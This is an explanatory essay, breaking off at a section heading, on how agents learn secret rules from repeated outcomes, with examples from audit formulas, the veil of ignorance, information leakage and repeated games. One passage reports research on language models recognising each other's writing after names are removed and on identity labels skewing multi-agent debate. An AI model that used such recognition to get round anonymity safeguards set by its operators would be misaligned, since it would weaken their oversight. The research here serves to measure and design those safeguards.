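# Why hiding rules from learning agents fails once outcomes reveal them

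## What is hidden, from whom, and the argument that hiding fails

People who set rules often keep part of them secret. Tax agencies do not publish the formula that picks returns for audit, lenders guard their scoring methods, and advertising platforms rank their customers by proprietary criteria. They usually hope that agents (people, firms or AI systems) who do not know how a rule works will not adapt their behaviour to it. But the same agents tend to face the same rule repeatedly, and they can learn something about it from each refusal, bill or grade.

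Suppose that several research teams share a pool of computers. Each day, a team asks for between 1 and 100 machine-hours and gets nothing if its request exceeds a secret cut-off, a whole number in the same range. The team sees only whether it got its hours. The manager has a decent reason to keep the cut-off secret. A team that knew it was 60 could ask for 60 hours every day, even when it needed only 20. Secrecy gives the team some incentive to ask for what it needs, because it risks getting nothing if it asks for more.

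The *rule* here is the mapping from what agents do to what they receive. *DIML* (An and Du, 2026) calls this a mechanism, and its examples of opaque ones include ad rankings, road tolls and the bonuses that labour platforms pay. An *outcome* is whatever an agent observes after acting, which in the pool is only a yes or no. A *repeated game* is the same situation played many times by players who remember the earlier rounds, as the teams do when they come back each day. Strictly, a game needs parties whose best choices depend on one another, so a pool with a fixed cut-off and plenty of machines is closer to a puzzle, and becomes a game once the manager reacts or the hours run short. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines a *strategy* as a program covering every point at which a player might have to choose. For example, a team could ask for 50, then go up ten after a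 grant and down ten after a refusal. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that nobody could do better by changing theirs alone. If every team knows that the cut-off is 60 and always has a use for more hours, asking for 60 every day is an equilibrium, because a team that asks for 61 gets nothing and one that asks for 59 gets an hour less than it could have.

In *Bayesian updating*, an agent gives each candidate rule a probability, then raises or lowers it according to how well that rule predicted what happened. Suppose a team initially considers all hundred cut-offs equally likely and asks for 50. A grant eliminates every cut-off below 50 and leaves 51 candidates, each with a probability of 1 in 51. If the pool also refuses one acceptable request in ten at random because machines break, a refusal no longer proves that the cut-off is below 50. It still lowers the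 probability that the cut-off is 50 or more from 51% to about 9% (0.051 divided by 0.541), so these random refusals slow the team's learning but don't prevent it.

### What designers hide, and why

A designer can hide four rather different things, and it matters a good deal which.

One thing that can be hidden is the agent's own position. The manager could have the teams vote on a cut-off before telling them which of them will get the heavy workloads. The philosopher John Rawls called this device the veil of ignorance. It is meant to make the vote impartial, since a team that does not know whether it will be a large or small user cannot tilt the vote in its own favor. The cut-off they choose can still be public.

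More often the secret is the rule itself. At the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), a computer scores each tax return with a formula called DIF, which estimates how likely the return is to contain an error, as the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) described in 1979. The highest-scoring returns go to human reviewers. Under the Internal Revenue Code's *Confidentiality and disclosure of returns and return information*, the agency need not reveal its standards for selecting returns if doing so would "seriously impair" enforcement. The Ninth Circuit's *Long v. U.S.* recounts that Congress added this protection after courts had ordered the release of tapes of tax data and the Supreme Court had put the order on hold. The secrecy extends to individual scores. Tax Notes' *Scores Used to Flag Returns for Audit Not Subject to Disclosure* (2019) reproduces an internal IRS email advising that the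 agency would withhold a single DIF score sought in litigation. Secrecy is meant to prevent gaming, since a filer who knew the formula could pad deductions up to the point where the score begins to climb, and to deter filers from padding at all, since without the formula they have to worry about every padded figure.

Firms also hide rules because a rule can reveal confidential facts about the business. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2023) considers a monopolist who posts the most profitable price. A buyer who knows what the seller believes about demand can work backwards from the price to the seller's costs, which may be a trade secret. Inventory and production capacity can leak in the same way. European law protects this interest only up to a point. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment.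 In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the customer has a right to learn which personal data were used in the assessment and how. A firm that claims a trade secret must give the material to a court or authority, which weighs the firm's interest against the customer's. The court also suggested that an explanation could state how far different data would have changed the result. For the pool, that would mean telling a refused team that a request for 40 would have been approved, which reveals much more than the refusal alone.

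A designer can also publish the procedure and hide only a value that is easy to replace, such as a password or a cryptographic key. Security engineers generally prefer this, following Kerckhoffs's nineteenth-century principle that a system should stay secure even if opponents know everything about it except the key. The pool's cut-off is a borderline case, because the teams know that it exists and lack only the number. It would work much like a key if the manager drew a new number every morning, but a number that stays the same for a year is effectively part of the rule.

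Finally, a designer can hide whether anyone is checking a given action. American tax law protects this too. Under the Internal Revenue Code, whether a return "was, is being, or will be examined" is confidential, and the agency may tell the taxpayer only if it decides that doing so would not seriously impair tax administration. The motive is again deterrence, since inspectors cannot check everything but want people to act as if they might be checked. A hidden check may be harder to learn by observation than a hidden formula, because an inspector can anticipate being studied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a fugitive who must cross a river by one of three bridges. One is safe, rocks fall on another, and cobras live on the last. By watching for a while, the fugitive might estimate the danger at 10% for the rocks and 20% for the cobras, because neither rocks nor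 cobras disguise their habits from an observer. An armed pursuer waiting at one of the bridges has reason to disguise hers, because she knows the fugitive can exploit any habit she has. A fixed cut-off is like the rocks, but an inspection schedule may be like the pursuer if whoever draws it up has considered who is watching.

Operators of AI agents now make such choices deliberately. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) treats the operator as an architect who decides which agents may observe which others, and *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) analyses schemes in which rewards depend on confidential information that not all the agents see. There is some evidence that withholding information can help. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) ran simulated auctions in which three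 buyers and three sellers, all copies of one language model, each named a single price. The agents knew either only how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost, or the exact figures. With only the rankings, copies of Claude Opus 5.5 realised 94.6% of the possible gains from trade and copies of Grok 4.7 realised 97.4%. With the exact figures, these shares fell to 64.1% and 62.1%, because the agents pressed for better prices and trades that would have benefited both sides fell through. Other models in other settings did better with exact figures. In a two-party barter game, for example, Claude Sonnet 5's result rose from 72.1% to 85.6%. The auction results are a fair argument for discretion, but each auction happened once, and the experiment varied what the agents knew about one another, not what they knew about the rule, so it is weak evidence of how agents would behave after a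 hundred rounds under a secret cut-off.

### The argument in five premises

The case against relying on secrecy starts from repetition. In *Calibrated Mechanism Design*, Doval and Smolin (2026) observe that ad auctions, loan-scoring algorithms and regulations tend to stay fixed while the same participants keep returning to them. They use a small example to show how this repetition affects a designer's secret. A seller knows whether demand is low or high, and the buyer thinks the two equally likely. The seller gives the good away if demand is low and charges 1.5 if it is high. The buyer values the good at either 0.5 or 1, and the chance of the higher value is two in three when demand is high and one in three when it is low. A buyer who values the good at 1 therefore sees a two-in-three chance of the high price and expects to pay 1 on average. A buyer who values it at 0.5 sees a one-in-three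 chance and expects to pay 0.5. Both expect to break even, so either will take part once, and the seller keeps the whole surplus.

If demand stays the same and the buyer can return, the scheme lasts exactly one purchase. She then knows either that the good will always be free or that the price is 1.5, in which case she never returns. A buyer who somehow observed nothing about what she received or paid would keep taking part indefinitely.

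Stronger concealment does not obviously help. Canetti and colleagues prove that a designer can commit to a rule and let the players verify that each outcome follows from it, without ever disclosing the rule to anyone. Their guarantee rests on standard cryptographic assumptions, and it addresses the old complaint that the owner of a secret rule can quietly change it. But it cannot hide the information in the outcome itself, from which, they note, a player may learn quite a lot. In their opening example, a buyer whose valuation falls short of a secret price learns only that the price is higher. A team whose request the pool has just refused is in nearly the same position, except that it will ask again the next day with a different number.

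The general argument needs five things to be true:

1. Outcomes depend on the hidden rule.
2. Agents see enough outcomes.
3. From those outcomes they can infer what matters to them about the rule.
4. That knowledge lets them do what the designer wanted to prevent.
5. The rule stays in force long enough for the knowledge to be worth having.

All five hold in the pool more or less by construction, so it may not generalise. Each has cases that challenge it.

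Agents can learn a hidden rule from outcomes only if the outcomes depend on it. The manager might grant every request on the day, quietly log the ones above the cut-off, and raise them only when a team's contract comes up for renewal. Until then, the teams could learn nothing from the daily outcomes, which would be the same whatever the cut-off was. A designer can also weaken this dependence on purpose. In Doval and Smolin's framework, a rule reveals more the more it depends on what the designer knows, so a seller who charged the same price in both states would reveal nothing about demand but would no longer profit from knowing it.

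Whether agents see enough outcomes to infer a hidden rule depends partly on how often they act, so the argument does not cover one-off decisions. It also depends on which actions they try. If no team ever asks for more than 10 hours, years of grants will not show whether the cut-off is 20 or 90. A penalty may stay unknown for the same reason if it frightens everyone away. But agents can pool their observations and find patterns that no single agent could see. Bryant and Huang (2023), in *New Evidence on Racial Disparities in IRS Audit Selection*, summarise a working paper that compared audit rates across households. It found that the IRS was 2.9 to 4.7 times as likely to audit Black filers as other filers, under a confidential process that was supposed to be blind to race.

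That finding revealed an effect of the formula but not the formula itself, which is a general difficulty with inference. An and Du show that an observer can learn much about a hidden payout rule by watching agents adapt to it, but they also stress that different rules can produce identical equilibria. Once every team asks for 60 hours each day, nobody finds out whether a request for 80 would be refused or charged a ruinous fee. This gap may be harmless to a team that only wants 60 hours, which is why the third premise covers only what matters to the agents, not the whole rule. A well-made cryptographic key is harder to infer, since watching it accept and reject guesses brings an attacker practically no closer to it. Agents may also get the rule wrong. In the Los Angeles Times' *Tips on How to Keep Off the IRS' Audit List* (1996), the statistician Amir Aczel claimed to have broken the DIF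 formula, and said that the computer was sure to flag a small business whose deductions exceeded 63% of its income, with a "caution point" at 52%. Some experts doubted that he had cracked it, and because the formula was still secret, an ordinary reader had no good way to tell.

If Aczel was right, a dishonest filer could stop padding at 51%, while an honest filer with heavy start-up costs could do little except keep the receipts, as Aczel advised and as the IRS would presumably want anyway. Whether knowing a rule defeats its designer's purpose therefore depends on the rule and on who has learned it. It plainly did in a story Canetti and colleagues retell about the poet Goethe, who wanted to find out what a poem was worth to his publisher. He left a secret minimum price with his lawyer and invited a bid, but the lawyer leaked the price. The publisher could then bid exactly that amount, so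 the bid no longer showed what the poem was worth to the publisher. Knowledge of past inspections may be much less useful if the inspector picks the next target by lot.

The designer has the most direct control over the last premise. If a manager sets a new cut-off every morning, yesterday's refusals are no guide to today's, and changing a key after a suspected leak makes the stolen one useless. Few rules are as easy to replace as a number, though. A lender that changed its scoring method every month would need each new method to pick out good borrowers, and the methods might therefore be similar enough for borrowers to reuse most of what they had learned.

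## The veil of ignorance and how long it lasts

Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi both built accounts of fairness on the veil of ignorance, but they disagreed about what people behind it would choose. Suppose the manager of the computing pool lets the teams pick between two arrangements before they learn their roles. Under either arrangement, half the teams get a favoured role and half get a lesser one. The first arrangement gives the two roles 10 and 6 units of benefit a day, and the second gives them 14 and 4. Each team then has to consider how it would fare in both roles under each arrangement.

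Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, gave the chooser an equal chance of ending up in anyone's place. The chooser must also judge each place by the tastes of the person who occupies it, as Heath (1988) explains. With n people whose utilities are u₁ to uₙ, the chooser's expected utility is (u₁ + … + uₙ)/n, so a rational chooser picks the society with the highest average. The essay *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* quotes his remark that this follows "without any additional ethical postulates". If the pool's units measure utility, the chooser picks the second arrangement, which averages 9 against the first's 8. If the units are money and each doubling of income adds the same utility, average utility rises with the product of the incomes, so the chooser narrowly prefers the first, because 10 × 6 is more than 14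 × 4. Harsanyi's chooser can favour equality, but only to the extent that an extra unit is worth more to people who have little.

Rawls expected choosers to protect whoever ends up worst off, which in the pool means choosing 6 over 4. He also hides more from them. In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published in 1971), they do not know their class, their talents, what they want from life, how they feel about risk or even which generation they belong to. Unlike Harsanyi, he does not let them assume an equal chance of every position. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, they still know general facts about economics, psychology, biology and the other sciences. They need those facts to predict how a rule would work. In the pool, the teams could know how research groups generally use computers, but not which group they are.

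Neither version relies on kindness. Rawls assumes that the parties are unwilling to sacrifice their interests to one another, but a selfish party can't rig the rules because he "does not know how to tailor principles to his advantage". The parties are impartial because they lack information. Rawls also requires them to choose principles that everyone will know about, so the rules themselves stay public.

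### Choosing once and acting every day

Rawls's veil has to hold for only one hypothetical decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as a thought experiment that people can use to work out what they already believe about justice, so it does not matter that they know who they are. The parties settle terms in perpetuity, and Rawls treats the result as final. The parties have already taken their own interests into account, so people cannot later "count them a second time because we do not like the result".

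The parties also have to plan for the day the veil lifts. *The Original Position*, a set of teaching notes from Pomona College, explains that they cannot choose rules they could not keep, a limit Rawls calls the *strains of commitment*. They know that they have a sense of justice and will try to honour the agreement, but they also know that some rules would be too demanding to live with. Suppose a third arrangement gave the pool's roles 20 and 0. Its average of 10 is higher than that of either other arrangement, but half the teams would get nothing, day after day, and would be strongly tempted to cheat or leave. A team that foresees this has a reason to vote against the arrangement before it knows its own role.

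A designer can also use ignorance as a standing safeguard, by keeping people from knowing whom their decisions favour for as long as they make them. Vermeule (2001) distinguishes constitutional rules of this kind from the uncertainty people face when they first choose a constitution. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* draws on Rawls's idea as an inspiration for blinding human or machine decision-makers. This kind of ignorance is much harder to maintain, because it has to last as long as the decisions do and decision-makers can learn the hidden fact in another way. The Manhattan Institute (2026) reports an experiment in which language models chose between pairs of candidates for promotions, university places and loans. Most models picked women slightly more often than men. Deleting the gender field reduced the gap but did not close it, probably because the candidates' names still indicated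 their gender.

In *The Reason of Rules*, Brennan and Buchanan (1985) describe a *veil of uncertainty* that arises without anyone imposing it. People who choose a general, long-lasting rule are often unsure how it will affect them, because so much may change while it is in force. In their example, a dairy farmer would fight a cut in milk price supports, which would almost surely cost him money, but might support a general ban on political interference with prices, because he cannot tell how he would fare under it. Brennan and Buchanan expect people in this position to give priority to avoiding disasters. Hardly anyone would agree to let a citizen chosen by lot decide whom to imprison, even though everyone would have the same chance of being chosen.

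Brennan and Buchanan count it as an advantage that people need not pretend to forget who they are. But a durable rule leaves people uncertain how it will affect them only if their circumstances may change. The economist Bryan Caplan objects in *Magna Carta Club* that most constitutional rules permanently lock in existing political advantages. A team that is the heaviest user today, and expects to be in ten years, is not uncertain how a ten-year cut-off will affect it. Econlib's *Rules for Non-Radicals* accepts that uncertainty widens the scope for agreement but leaves open whether it is enough to make agreement unanimous. Relying on durability as a safeguard is also awkward because people who can't predict a long-lived rule's effects when they choose it have plenty of time to discover them later.

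### What people endorsed after learning their position

Rawls predicted that people behind a veil of ignorance would favour the worst-off and would stand by that choice later. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) tested both predictions in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*. They recruited 2,508 people in Britain across five online studies and analysed the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test. Each participant harvested trees in a group of four, on fields that ranged from sparse to dense, for a bonus that grew with every tree. The other three members were bots, though in four of the studies the researchers said they were people. Participants chose whether an AI assistant would collect trees for the players who started worst off or collect as many trees as possible by helping players in denser fields. Some participants chose before they learned which field was theirs, and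 a control group chose afterwards.

Most participants behind the veil chose to help the worst-off. The veil multiplied the odds of that choice by 9.3 in the first study, by 2.6 and 2.2 in two larger preregistered ones, and by 4.5 in a study where participants knew that the others were bots. (A factor of 2.6 would raise the share making that choice from 50% to about 72%.) In the remaining study, participants saw bar charts of the outcomes but only the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B", and the effect was not statistically significant. A veil may work partly by getting people to think in words about fairness. In the first study, whether participants mentioned fairness when explaining themselves accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, against 6.5% for their attitudes to risk. This is some evidence that the veil does more than make people cautious, though participants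 gave their explanations after choosing and may have adjusted them to fit their choices.

To see whether the choices lasted, the researchers then gave each participant a random new field and asked which principle they would want for another round. The most useful cases are those in which the old principle would now put the participant at a disadvantage. In the second study, some participants had chosen to help the worst-off, had benefited from that help in a poor field, and now held a good one. Of these, 66% of the veil group kept their principle, compared with 30% of the controls. Of those who had chosen to maximise the harvest and now held a poor field, only 29% of the veil group and 33% of the controls kept theirs. In this study at least, veil participants were much more likely to keep a principle that helped the worst-off than one that maximised the harvest.

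The gap between 66% and 30% partly reflects who is in each group. The controls picked the principle knowing that they held a poor field, so many of them may never have cared about fairness. The additional round was hypothetical, so nobody lost money by being consistent. In the study with acknowledged bots and the one with abstract labels, veiled participants were not significantly more likely than controls to keep a costly choice. Even in the favourable case, about a third of the veil group switched after one round in which the principle had helped them, and this result doesn't show what they would do after a hundred rounds in which it helped somebody else.

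Earlier experiments found broadly similar first choices, though the details differed. Weidinger and colleagues cite laboratory work by Norman Frohlich and others in which people favoured a hybrid that combined a guaranteed minimum for everyone with elements of maximisation. Weidinger and colleagues did not offer a hybrid, so some of their participants may have chosen the closest available option. One of the researchers told PsyPost (2023) that it would be good to see whether the results replicate across regions and cultures, and how they change with other uses of AI.

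### Language models behind a veil

A volunteer in a veil-of-ignorance experiment still knows who she is outside it. *Justice After Identity* (2026) gives the example of a wealthy respondent, who brings a lifetime of wealth to the exercise. It suggests that a language model, which has no fixed material position, might come closer to Rawls's imagined chooser, though the model would still depend heavily on human writing.

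Dong, Ma and colleagues tested this with four open models in *Fairness Behind the Veil*. The models chose among societies ranging from one with incomes of $100,000 and $10,000 to one where everybody had $40,000. When they did not know their position and each society could come with low, moderate or high social mobility, they picked the equal society in 190 of 400 trials. When they had a known starting position and could migrate, they picked it in 43 of 782. Knowing their position may not explain the drop, because the options had also changed. The equal society no longer came with any mobility, while a rival with incomes of $50,000 and $35,000 came with high mobility. The choices also don't look especially selfish. Models that started on $100,000 moved to that rival 61 times in 100, although nobody there earned more than $50,000.

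Developers also use anonymity as a standing safeguard when several models deliberate. In *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026), councils of four models answered clinical cases and then ranked one another's answers with the names removed, so that a model's name would not sway the ranking. *When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) measured how much such labels matter. In the main experiments, five copies of one model debated a question, and each saw its own last answer and one peer's. When the two answers differed, the researchers recorded how often the model adopted the peer's answer and how often it kept its own. They attribute the difference between these two rates to how strongly the model believed each answer and to the extra weight it gave to the label "self" or "peer". Among identical copies, the effect of belief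 should cancel out on average, so any large remaining difference is due to the labels.

With identity labels, a version of Alibaba's Qwen model adopted the peer's answer in 80% of disagreements on medical questions and kept its own in 19%. Without them, the rates were 51% and 49%. Removing the labels also made the model 64.3% less likely to abandon a right answer for a wrong one, but also 14.9% less likely to correct a wrong one. Hiding identity clearly worked here, but these figures come from the first round of debate, when a model has had little chance to learn how its peers write. Choi and colleagues also found that the distortions build up over further rounds when identities are visible, so anonymity would be most useful in the later rounds.

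Models can sometimes recognise each other's writing even when identifying information is removed, and more text makes this easier. In *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*, Dietrich (2026) had several models analyse political statements, removed the identifying information from the prompts, and tested whether other models could tell which model had written each analysis. Without any examples, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right author from four about 70% of the time, while Llama 3.3 did no better than guessing. With 40 labelled examples, Claude reached 99.6%. A much smaller model that Dietrich trained for the task scored 0.87 out of 1 after about 220 texts and 0.98 after about 440. Some clues were obvious, such as GPT-5.2's frequent use of the phrase "not verifiable as stated". Dietrich did not test whether models treat a peer differently once they have recognised it. Paraphrasing every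 answer before passing it on would remove more of the clues, but might also change what the answers mean.

Operators can easily misjudge whether a veil of this kind has any effect. In *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation* (2026), Dietrich measured how far models moved their scores towards those of their peers. Names in two channels of the system had opposite effects, which became visible only when Dietrich hid both. Hiding the names in one channel changed the result by at most 0.018 points, when typical movements were between 0.2 and 0.6, so an operator who tried only that might have concluded that identity made no difference.

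### Learning a role from its results

An agent can discover its position without clues from names or writing style, because its position affects what it earns. Suppose the pool adopts the arrangement with average benefits of 10 and 6 units a day, and the manager never tells the teams which role they have. Daily results have a standard deviation of 4 in either role. A team that knows the two averages might guess that it has the favoured role whenever its own average is above 8. If daily results are independent and follow a bell curve, that guess is wrong 31% of the time after one day and 16% after four.

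The standard error of an average over n days is 4/√n, or 1 after 16 days. The two possible averages are then four standard errors apart, and the guess is wrong only about 2% of the time. If a team thought both roles equally likely at the start and has averaged exactly 10, the odds that it has the favoured role are nearly 3,000 to 1, so for practical purposes it knows its role. Noisier results would slow this down and a wider gap between the roles would speed it up, because both affect how much information each outcome carries about the role.

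The manager could restore the veil by redrawing the roles every morning. After sixteen days, a team could estimate from its results roughly how lucky it had been, but it could not predict its next role, much as past inspections are little help in predicting the next target of an inspector who picks by lot. Any decision that ought to be impartial would have to come before the day's draw. Redrawing every four days would be less disruptive, but by the end of each four-day period a team could guess its role correctly 84% of the time.

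Redrawing positions disrupts continuity. A team halfway through a month-long simulation cannot sensibly become a light user tomorrow, and people who change jobs every day don't get very good at any of them. Many positions cannot be redrawn at all, including most of those Rawls had in mind, such as talent and family background.

Redrawing roles daily also changes the teams' choice. With fixed roles, a team gets about 1,000 or 600 units over a hundred days under the first arrangement, depending on its role. Under the second, whose roles bring 14 and 4 units a day, it gets about 1,400 or 400. A cautious team behind a veil has good reason to prefer the first. With daily draws, every team gets about 800 units under the first arrangement and about 900 under the second, so even a cautious team should prefer the second. The redraw keeps teams ignorant of tomorrow's role, but it also removes most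 of the reason to protect the lesser role, because no team holds it for long.

If the roles have to stay fixed, the manager can still hold the vote before assigning them and refuse to reopen it. The chosen arrangement can then stay in force long after every team has worked out its role, provided the losing teams can bear it. If the manager instead asks the teams to share out scarce hours fairly each morning, and relies on them not knowing whom a given split would favour, their answers can be expected to stay impartial for perhaps two weeks. The drawback of the binding vote is that if the teams learn that the arrangement works badly for everyone, they will know their roles in any second vote.

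## How outcomes give away a hidden rule

A team can work out in advance how long it will take to find the pool's cut-off. An answer that rules out half of the equally likely candidates carries one *bit* of information. Identifying one cut-off among 100 equally likely candidates takes log₂ 100, or about 6.64 bits, since halving 100 candidates six times still leaves more than one. *Leakage* is the information about a hidden rule that each outcome carries, measured in bits. A yes-or-no answer leaks at most one bit, and it leaks a full bit only when the team considers the two answers equally likely.

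The team should therefore ask each day for the number that splits the remaining candidates in half. Suppose the cut-off is 60. The team asks for 51 hours and gets them, which leaves 51 to 100. It asks for 76 and gets nothing, which leaves 51 to 75. It is then refused 63, granted 57 and 60, and refused 61, which leaves only 60. The search takes six days, three of them without machines, and no cut-off would take more than seven. A cautious team that started at 1 hour and asked for one more each day would need 61 days. Its second request, for 2 hours, would reveal only about 0.08 bits on average, because 99 of the 100 possible cut-offs would allow it. The cautious team would also collect only 21 machine-hours in the first six days, compared with 168 for the team that halves the range.

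Seven requests are enough only because the teams know that the rule is a single cut-off. If the manager set a separate cut-off for each day of the week, the secret would contain about 46.5 bits and the search could take seven weeks. If she approved an arbitrary list of numbers, so that a grant at 40 gave no clue about 41, the secret would contain 100 bits and a team would have to try every number. But it is hard to think of a purpose for such a list. Useful rules tend to be regular, which makes them quicker to find.

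### Wrong answers and shared answers

Suppose the pool's software gives the wrong answer to one request in ten, granting some that it should refuse and refusing some that it should grant. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (Gu and Xu, 2023) analyses this kind of search. If p is the chance of a wrong answer, each answer carries at most 1 − h(p) bits, where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty that the errors add. For p = 0.1 that is 0.53 bits, so a team needs about 13 requests (6.64 / 0.53 = 12.5) instead of seven. *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022) compares such a search to sending a message over an unreliable line, with the hidden number as the message and each question as one use of the line. In the pool's case, the message is the cut-off that the manager wants to keep to herself, and each request reveals up to about half a bit of it.

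Thirteen requests is a minimum. Gu and Xu's formula, which is exact only for very large searches, gives about 18 requests for 99% certainty, and an older result they cite guarantees an average of no more than 31. A team can search efficiently by Bayesian updating, asking each day for a number near the middle of what remains likely. Broken machines that only turn a yes into a no, at the same rate of one in ten, leave more information in each answer, up to 0.76 bits, because a grant still proves that the request was within the cut-off.

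The manager can buy more time with more errors. If the software gets 40% of its answers wrong, each carries only 0.03 bits and a team needs at least 230 requests, which is most of a year. By then, though, the pool is also mishandling two honest requests in five. At 50% the answers leak nothing, because they no longer depend on the cut-off at all. (A *privacy budget*, which caps the total leakage in advance, faces the same trade-off between secrecy and accuracy.)

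Teams can shorten the search by sharing their answers. If k teams ask for k different numbers on the same day, their answers divide the range into k + 1 parts, so without errors they need only the smallest number of days d for which (k + 1)ᵈ is at least 100. Four teams need three days and nine need two. The nine would ask for 11, 21, 31 and so on up to 91 on the first day. If the answers showed that the cut-off lies between 51 and 60, they would ask for 52 to 60 on the second. Each team makes only two requests, but together they make 18, more than one team would need on its own, because requests made on the same day can't be adjusted to each other's answers.

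If the software errs one time in ten, the nine teams can all ask for the same number and believe the majority answer, which will be wrong less than once in a thousand days. They could then search as a single team would with a perfectly reliable pool, and finish in a week with a total risk of error below 1%. A designer who judges the safety of a secret by how often each customer acts will therefore overestimate that safety if the customers talk to one another.

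### When acting on a secret reveals it

So far the pool has responded mechanically. A cleverer designer might choose her actions to reveal less, but it is not obvious how much that would help. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler studied this question for two players with directly opposed interests, in reports for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency between 1966 and 1968 (listed in Neyman (2012), *The Maximal Variation of Martingales of Probabilities and Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*). For example, an uninformed player might not know a competitor's real costs (Nobel Prize, *Popular information* on Aumann's award).

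*Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2018) describes the standard version, a two-player game in which whatever one player wins, the other loses. One of several payoff tables is chosen at random and used in every round, and only player 1 learns which. Each player sees the other's actions, but player 2 does not see the payoffs.

We can use the pool to illustrate the best-known example. Suppose it has two clusters of machines, East and West. Every day a rogue team runs forbidden jobs on one cluster, and the manager inspects one. Only one cluster keeps usable logs, and only the manager knows which. She scores 1 if she inspects that cluster on a day when the team misused it, and 0 otherwise. The team can see which cluster she inspected, but any penalties arrive at the end of the year.

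| Manager inspects | East has logs, team uses East | East has logs, team uses West | West has logs, team uses East | West has logs, team uses West |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| West | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the team initially thinks the two clusters are equally likely to have the logs. If the manager uses her secret and inspects the cluster with the logs, the team has to guess which one that is, and she wins half a point on average. By the next morning the team knows where the logs are and uses the other cluster from then on, so she never wins again. If she instead tosses a coin every day to decide which cluster to inspect, the team learns nothing from her choices. She picks the cluster with the logs half the time and finds the team there on half of those days, so she averages a quarter of a point a day. Over a hundred days, she wins an average of 25 points by tossing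 the coin, compared with half a point by using the secret from the start. She can do slightly better by tossing the coin for 99 days and using the secret on the last, when the team can no longer act on what it learns.

More generally, let p be the probability the team assigns to East having the logs. The *non-revealing value* u(p) is the most the manager can guarantee per round if she acts as though she did not know the secret. Suppose she inspects East with probability x. She expects xp if the team uses East and (1 − x)(1 − p) if it uses West. The team will use whichever site gives her less, so she should make the two amounts equal by setting x = 1 − p. Both are then p(1 − p), so u(p) = p(1 − p). For p = 1/2, this is the 1/4 she earned with the coin.

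The manager can also reveal part of the secret by giving a hint that moves the team's belief to one of two new values, p₁ or p₂, and then ignoring the secret. Aumann and Maschler's *splitting lemma* shows that she can bring about any such pair whose average, weighted by how likely each value is, equals the original p. Her expected payoff is then the average of u(p₁) and u(p₂) with the same weights. On a graph of u, this is the height at p of the straight line joining the curve's points at p₁ and p₂. The *concave envelope* of u, written cav u, is the lowest curve that lies on or above u and never bends upward, like a string pulled tight over the graph. Aumann and Maschler proved that in a long game the informed player can guarantee cav u(p) per round and no more.

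In the inspection game, u(p) = p(1 − p) is already concave, so it equals its concave envelope and no hint can help the manager. The best she can do is 1/4 a day, which she gets by acting exactly as if she didn't know where the logs are.

Renault's proof shows that she cannot beat the envelope, because any use she makes of her secret gives some of it away. Suppose that the team knows her strategy, updates its belief after each round and plays the best response to the average of the two tables at that belief. The belief is a probability, so it must stay between 0 and 1. This limits how much it can keep moving, so over a long game it moves very little in most rounds. The average movement in a round equals how much her action depended on the secret. Once the belief has settled, she must therefore be acting almost as if she didn't know the secret, and she can earn hardly more than u at that belief.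 The average of u over all the beliefs where it might settle is at most cav u(p).

### When it pays to disclose

Reversing the signs in the table reverses the advice. Suppose that one of the two clusters overheats if a backup and a heavy job run on it together, and that only the manager knows which one. Each day she chooses where to run the backup, while a saboteur chooses where to run a heavy job, trying to cause an outage. She loses 1 for each outage. If she tosses a coin, she loses 1/4 a day on average. If she always runs the backup on the sound cluster, the saboteur soon learns which one is weak but can't cause an outage. Here u(p) is −p(1 − p), which is zero at both ends and negative in between, and the string stretched across it lies at 0, so full disclosure is her best policy and she loses nothing.

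In other games, a partial hint is best. In one of Renault's examples, the informed player averages 0 in the long run whether she discloses everything or nothing. If she instead picks one of her two rows at random, with probability 3/4 for the row associated with the true table, and plays it forever, she averages 1 a round. Her choice reveals about 0.19 bits of the one-bit secret and moves her opponent's belief in a given table from 1/2 to either 3/4 or 1/4. With that much doubt left, every response loses him at least 1 a round on average.

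Acting on a secret therefore reveals it. The manager who knows where the logs are gains from knowing only if she goes there more often than chance, and the team can learn the location from that pattern. Likewise, a tax agency uses its secret audit formula whenever it picks a return, and a formula that never affected an audit would stay secret but have no use. The overheating cluster suggests that a designer can check whether she would lose anything if the agents knew the secret. In that case she would not, because her gain depends on her being right about the machines, whether or not anyone else is wrong.

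Designers and agents seldom have directly opposed interests, so the theorem is closer to a worst case than to a description of the pool. A manager who wants the hours to go to the teams that need them shares that aim with at least the honest teams, and Doval and Smolin's seller wants her buyers to come back. Games without opposed payoffs usually have many equilibria, so precise predictions are harder. *Repeated games with incomplete information on one side* simplifies the analysis by focusing on equilibria in which the informed player reveals information in only finitely many periods.

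People seem to find it easier to use a secret than to ignore it. In *Using or Hiding Private Information?*, Jacquemet and Koessler (2011) had volunteers play the inspection game with payoffs ten times as large, so that using the secret earned 5 once and ignoring it earned 2.5 a round. In another game, using the secret earned 5 in the first round and 4 in each later one, against 2.5 for ignoring it. The games lasted one to five rounds, and the volunteers played each type 20 times to gain experience. They used their information very accurately when using it was the better choice, but did not manage to ignore it completely when they should have. Even so, they did no worse than players without the information, and its value fell as the games got longer, as the theory predicts. But five rounds is a short test of a theorem about the long run, and an inspector with a hundred days would have many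 more chances to use the secret by mistake.

### What the theorem depends on

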